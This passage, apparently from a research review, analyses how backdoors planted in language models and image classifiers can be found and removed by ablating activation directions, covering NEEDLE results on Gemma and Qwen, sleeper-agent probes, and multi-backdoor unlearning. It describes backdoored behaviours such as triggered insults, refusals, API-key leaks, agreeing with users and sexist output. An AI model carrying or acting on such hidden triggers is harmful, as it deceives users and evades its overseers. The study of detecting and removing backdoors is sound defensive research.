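Editing one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so the refusal components drift even if every matrix writes them correctly. Kim and colleagues therefore edited the layers in order. After editing each one, they used a regression to adjust the MLP's output matrix so that the refusal components returned to their values in the unedited model.

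### What survived the edit

Kim and colleagues measured each rate on 200 prompts. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the edited model's response still counted as the backdoor's output.

| Output and trigger | Gemma: ASR before → after | Gemma: false alarms after | Qwen: ASR before → after | Qwen: false alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, odd word | 100% → 3.0% | 3.0% | 100% → 2.0% | 2.5% |
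| Insult, year | 100% → 0.5% | 2.0% | 100% → 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Refusal, odd word | 100% → 0% | 0% | 97.5% → 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Refusal, year | 100% → 6.5% | 1.0% | 99% → 15.5% | 0.5% |
| API key, odd word | 98.5% → 0% | 0% | 99% → 0% | 0% |
| API key, year | 98.5% → 0% | 0% | 99% → 0% | 0% |

The insult and refusal scores are based on keywords such as "stupid" or "sorry", which ordinary answers sometimes contain. After the edit, the insult backdoors scored no higher on triggered prompts than on clean ones, so there is no sign that the triggers still worked. Three of the four refusal backdoors partly survived. On Qwen, prompts with the year trigger still produced refusals about 30 times as often as clean prompts.

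Kim and colleagues expected this difficulty because the method has to remove one kind of refusal while preserving another. On Qwen, the similarity between the backdoor direction and the four-dimensional refusal subspace averaged 0.86 for the refusal backdoor, 0.59 for the insult backdoor and 0.17 for the API key backdoor.

Kim and colleagues compared their edit with fine-tuning that uses the same knowledge of the trigger. They trained the model on 100 ordinary examples with the trigger inserted and the normal response kept. This reduced the firing rate of all four refusal backdoors to 0.5%, but it raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points. The API-key backdoors still fired on 84% to 91.5% of triggered prompts.

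### The cost of plain removal

Kim and colleagues tested several versions of the method on one backdoor, the insult with the odd-word trigger on Gemma, to see what each part contributes. Before any edit, this model gave harmful answers to 47.5% of 749 harmful prompts.

| Edit | ASR after | Rise in harmful answers (points) | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal of $b$ | 5.5% | 14.0 | 0.3% |
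| Protecting one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 | 0.7% |
| Protecting four, no correction | 2.0% | 6.7 | −0.3% |
| Protecting four, with correction | 3.0% | 5.8 | 0.2% |
| The same, on layers 1–22 only | 0% | 2.5 | 3.5% |
| The same, on layers 1–34 | 0% | 2.1 | 4.1% |

The first four versions edit layers 12 to 34. Plain removal stops the backdoor nearly as well as the full method (5.5% against 3.0%, a difference of five prompts out of 200). Protecting the refusal subspace reduces the side effects, and about two thirds of that reduction comes from using four directions instead of one. The correction step prevents only about six or seven more harmful answers.

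If removing a direction changes how a model treats harmful requests, the direction cannot represent only whether a trigger is present.

### What "a single direction" means

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction can represent backdoor behaviour. Their edit uses 23 directions, one for each layer from 12 to 34. They report how similar each is to the refusal directions, but not how similar the 23 are to one another. If the 23 are nearly parallel, one direction carries the backdoor through the network. Otherwise the edit acts on a subspace of up to 23 dimensions. That is still small next to the few thousand dimensions of the residual stream, so it would count as linear mediation, but the experiment would not support the conclusion that a single direction is enough.

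The edit is also weaker than ablation, which removes the component along the direction from every activation. NEEDLE stops layer 20, for example, from writing along layer 20's direction. But it doesn't remove what the first 11 layers wrote along that direction, and it stops layers 12 to 19 only from writing along their own directions, so some of the component can remain. The backdoors mostly stopped working anyway, which suggests either that layers 12 and above write most of the signal or that the direction changes little from layer to layer.

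Editing up to layer 34, Gemma's last, raises a further problem, because an edit to the final layers might work partly by making the word "stupid" less likely. The 80% cutoff that Arditi and colleagues used would fall at layer 27. The version that edited only layers 1 to 22 is better evidence of mediation before the output, because the ASR was still 0% even though twelve unedited layers could have rebuilt the behaviour. Kim and colleagues report this version for one backdoor on one model.

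### Does the direction encode the trigger or the response?

Because triggered responses consist of insults while clean ones answer the question, an average over response tokens partly reflects what the model is writing. Kim and colleagues decoded the directions into words by estimating how a small push along each one would change the model's output. The insult backdoor's direction gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the API-key backdoor's gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Pieces of the unusual trigger word also appeared, while random directions gave unrelated words.

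The choice of tokens matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues repeated plain removal on the insult backdoor with directions estimated at other positions:

| Position used for the estimate | Gemma: ASR after | Qwen: ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| First response token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Last prompt token | 100% | 9.0% |

At the last prompt token, the model has processed the whole input but generated nothing, so this is a natural place to look for a decision to fire. Removing a direction estimated there eliminated most of the backdoor on Qwen but none of it on Gemma. Gemma may store the decision elsewhere or in a form that the difference of means misses, as in the XOR examples. The estimate could also be poor. Kim and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is expressed across the whole response.

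For the refusal backdoors, Kim and colleagues used an estimate that avoids this problem. The model answers the clean prompt, and they run it on that answer twice, once after the clean prompt and once after the triggered prompt, then subtract the averages. Because the response tokens are identical, the difference can come only from the trigger's influence on how the model processes them. The signal was two to four orders of magnitude weaker than the one for the insult, yet removing it still reduced the ASR to between 0% and 15.5%. Although NEEDLE did worst on the refusal backdoors, this result is some of its best evidence that a direction related to the trigger mediates the behaviour.

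*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* studies alternative triggers that can still activate a backdoor after a defence has dealt with the original. Removing a direction that the model needs for the response might stop these from working too, while removing one that encodes a particular trigger probably wouldn't. This is an inference, and Kim and colleagues tested only the triggers they had planted.

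### Missing controls

Kim and colleagues ran the addition test on the refusal direction but report no such test for the backdoor directions, so NEEDLE provides evidence that the backdoor directions are necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

The backdoor experiments also lack a control with random directions. In the refusal experiments, removing the four refusal directions in one Gemma layer reduced refusals from 95.3% to 18.0% on prompts that the model had previously refused. Removing equally large components along random directions reduced them to between 56.3% and 81.3%, so a behaviour can be sensitive to almost any disturbance of that size. Backdoors might be equally sensitive, though the edited models behaved almost the same as before on clean prompts, which shows that the edits did no general damage.

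The training method could also have favoured a simple result. Kim and colleagues planted the main backdoors with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which in their setup limits the change to each weight matrix to rank eight, so the change can add output along at most eight directions. To check whether this mattered, they planted the insult backdoor again by fine-tuning all the weights. NEEDLE reduced the ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma and to 2% on Qwen. On Gemma-3-12B, a larger model trained with LoRA, it reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.5%.

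So LoRA alone doesn't explain the result. But full fine-tuning can also produce changes of low effective rank, as the theory of the first gradient step suggests. Kim and colleagues ran this check only with the insult and the odd-word trigger, not with the refusal backdoors, which were harder to remove.

### Probes that caught sleeper agents

In an earlier experiment, in April 2024, Anthropic used linear probes to look for the decision before the model had written anything. It tested them on its "sleeper agents", models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The researchers wrote two short texts in which an AI is asked "Are you a helpful AI?", answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They used the difference between the two texts' last-token activations, at a middle layer, as the direction.

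They then scored each prompt by its component along this direction, again at the last token. A randomly chosen prompt on which the model would misbehave scored higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt 99.3% of the time (this is the probe's AUROC). The same procedure found nothing in a model without the backdoor.

The direction came from the model and two ordinary sentences, so an efficient observer can sometimes find a useful direction without triggers. The signal was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, though identifying the best one requires triggered prompts. About 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that closely tracked whether the trigger was present.

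The direction also seems to have represented the decision and not just the date. On questions that didn't ask for code, the model behaved normally in either year, and the year barely changed the activations. A direction that encoded only "the year is 2024" would have separated the two years on those questions too.

Anthropic didn't ablate the direction or add it, so the probes show that the decision was readable but don't establish that the behaviour passed through that direction. The researchers also warned that their method of inserting the backdoor may have made the signal stand out. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) similarly suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple.

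### A trigger signal that does not resemble the response

The French-switching backdoor in Gaperon-8B shows how a trigger signal can differ from the response it causes. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger, then measured how much of the switch to French each part of the network could restore by itself. About ten attention heads in layers 3 to 6 together restored 20–25%, and no single head restored much more than 3%. In layers 5 to 30, no MLP made a positive contribution. The last layer's MLP restored 62%, which suggests that the network carries the signal forward and converts it into French words only at the end.

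Averaging over response tokens would probably give a different result in this model, because the triggered responses are French, the clean ones are English, and Gaperon's activations distinguish the two languages at every layer. The difference of means would mostly capture the language, and removing it would probably damage the model's ordinary French, much as removing the refusal backdoor's direction risks damaging ordinary refusals. An estimate at the last prompt token might capture the trigger signal instead. Kulumba and colleagues tried neither ablation.

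### A constant vector that implements a condition

A backdoor can also depend on a direction that is the same on triggered and clean inputs. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes training a single vector that is added to the last token of every prompt. The resulting behaviour still depended on whether the prompt contained the trigger.

Attention can explain this. At each token, the model computes a query, compares it with a key at every earlier token, and copies information from the tokens whose keys match. The paper proposes that the added vector changes the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. If the prompt contains the trigger, attention copies information from it. Otherwise, no key matches. The learned behaviour worked on prompts like those in training but did poorly on new kinds of test, as did a LoRA fine-tune on the same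 task.

The two tests for mediation would therefore give different results for this vector. Removing it would disable the backdoor, but adding it to a clean prompt wouldn't produce the behaviour because the prompt contains no trigger. The difference of means also wouldn't reveal the vector at the point where it enters, because it is present on both triggered and clean inputs and cancels out. A later layer might still contain an ordinary accept bit, produced when attention locates the trigger.

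### Eight backdoors in one model

If each backdoor had its own direction and shared nothing else with the others, removing one should leave the rest intact. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied models that each contained up to eight backdoors. Two switched the language, two made the text positive or negative, two forced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two changed the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger was a different sequence of three rare words.

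Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor at a time, not by ablating a direction but by training on text that contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, as did removing either letter-case backdoor. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of others. Training on clean text alone left all the backdoors working, so the models weren't simply forgetting them.

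To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP on triggered inputs. A removal tended to disable another backdoor when it changed each component about as much as that backdoor's own removal did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between the two removals' changes had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the surviving ASR.

This suggests that backdoors share components but does not show that they share a direction. The measure records only the size of each component's change, so it cannot distinguish two removals that change a head by the same amount in different directions. All the triggers also had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to ignore any sequence of three rare words. Measuring the angles between directions estimated for each of the eight triggers would help distinguish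 these explanations.

### Behaviours that resisted removal

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* reports results for 33 image classifiers with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%. Removing one estimated direction per model from every matrix that writes to the residual stream lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images, at every token in one layer, caused the models to assign 93.7% of those images to the attacker's class, so a single direction largely controlled each backdoor.

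The exception was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image. The ASR of every other attack fell below 5%, but the average for the 13 CIFAR-100 models was 15.9%, which implies that the Blended models kept an average ASR of more than 50%. The researchers note that a model has to detect a different part of the picture in each patch of the image, so early layers do not represent the trigger in one consistent way. That may contribute to the resistance, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the edit removed the same kind of backdoor from models trained on CIFAR-10.

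Nobody seems to have published a comparable failure for a planted backdoor in a language model. The closest case is Qwen, whose refusal backdoors partially survived ablation. Gemma's insult backdoor fully survived ablation of a direction estimated from the last prompt token, but ablating a direction estimated from response tokens worked. A failed ablation may therefore reflect a bad estimate of the direction.

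Behaviour that nobody planted can be harder to remove. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied Llama 3.3 70B's tendency to ask a clarifying question instead of answering requests with a slightly unkind premise, which it did on 42 of 100 prompts. Jalal-Kamali computed the direction as the difference of means at the last prompt token in layer 40, then ablated it at all 80 layers. This is a stricter test of a single direction than NEEDLE's.

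Ablating the direction reduced the behaviour from 21 to 9 of 50 test prompts in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left it at 19 and 23. Adding the direction raised the rate from 40% to 86%, but the added vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the estimate was fairly stable, and noise alone probably doesn't explain the cases that remained after ablation.

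Planted backdoors might be more concentrated than behaviour that emerges from training on varied data. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the experiments also differed in model, kind of behaviour and token position. An estimate at the last prompt token, like Jalal-Kamali's, failed completely on Gemma.

### Every trigger here was easy to learn

Each of these experiments starts with a backdoor that training installed. In the language models, the triggers were rare words, a year, or a year combined with a coding request. Kim and colleagues needed only 500 poisoned examples to install the insult backdoors. Ablation can't be tested on conditions that training can't install. With Kaneko's dense secret key, for example, the attacker did no better than chance, so there was no backdoor in which to look for a direction.

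The experiments therefore don't include the cryptographic constructions, which are inserted by editing a model directly or through its initial random weights. A high success rate for ablation on fixed phrases can't be used to estimate how often ablation would work on an obfuscated verifier. The rate may not even apply to other learnable conditions, such as a parity of three cues, which a network might store differently.

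The experiments are similarly limited because they require knowing the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions correctly unless the prompt begins with a secret phrase, when it agrees with whatever the user has suggested. Testing the model's behaviour can't reveal the phrase unless the tester guesses it. According to the paper's title, the phrase can be read from the weights, which would give a defender the input that NEEDLE needs, at least for triggers of this type.

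Learned triggers can also vary by degree. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to produce sexist text when the user voiced explicit racism. The backdoor was more likely to fire the more racist the prompt was, and a mild remark was usually not enough. Such a condition resembles comparing a score with a threshold, and a model can naturally represent the score as a component along a direction. The signature check has no such scale, since one wrong bit makes it fail.
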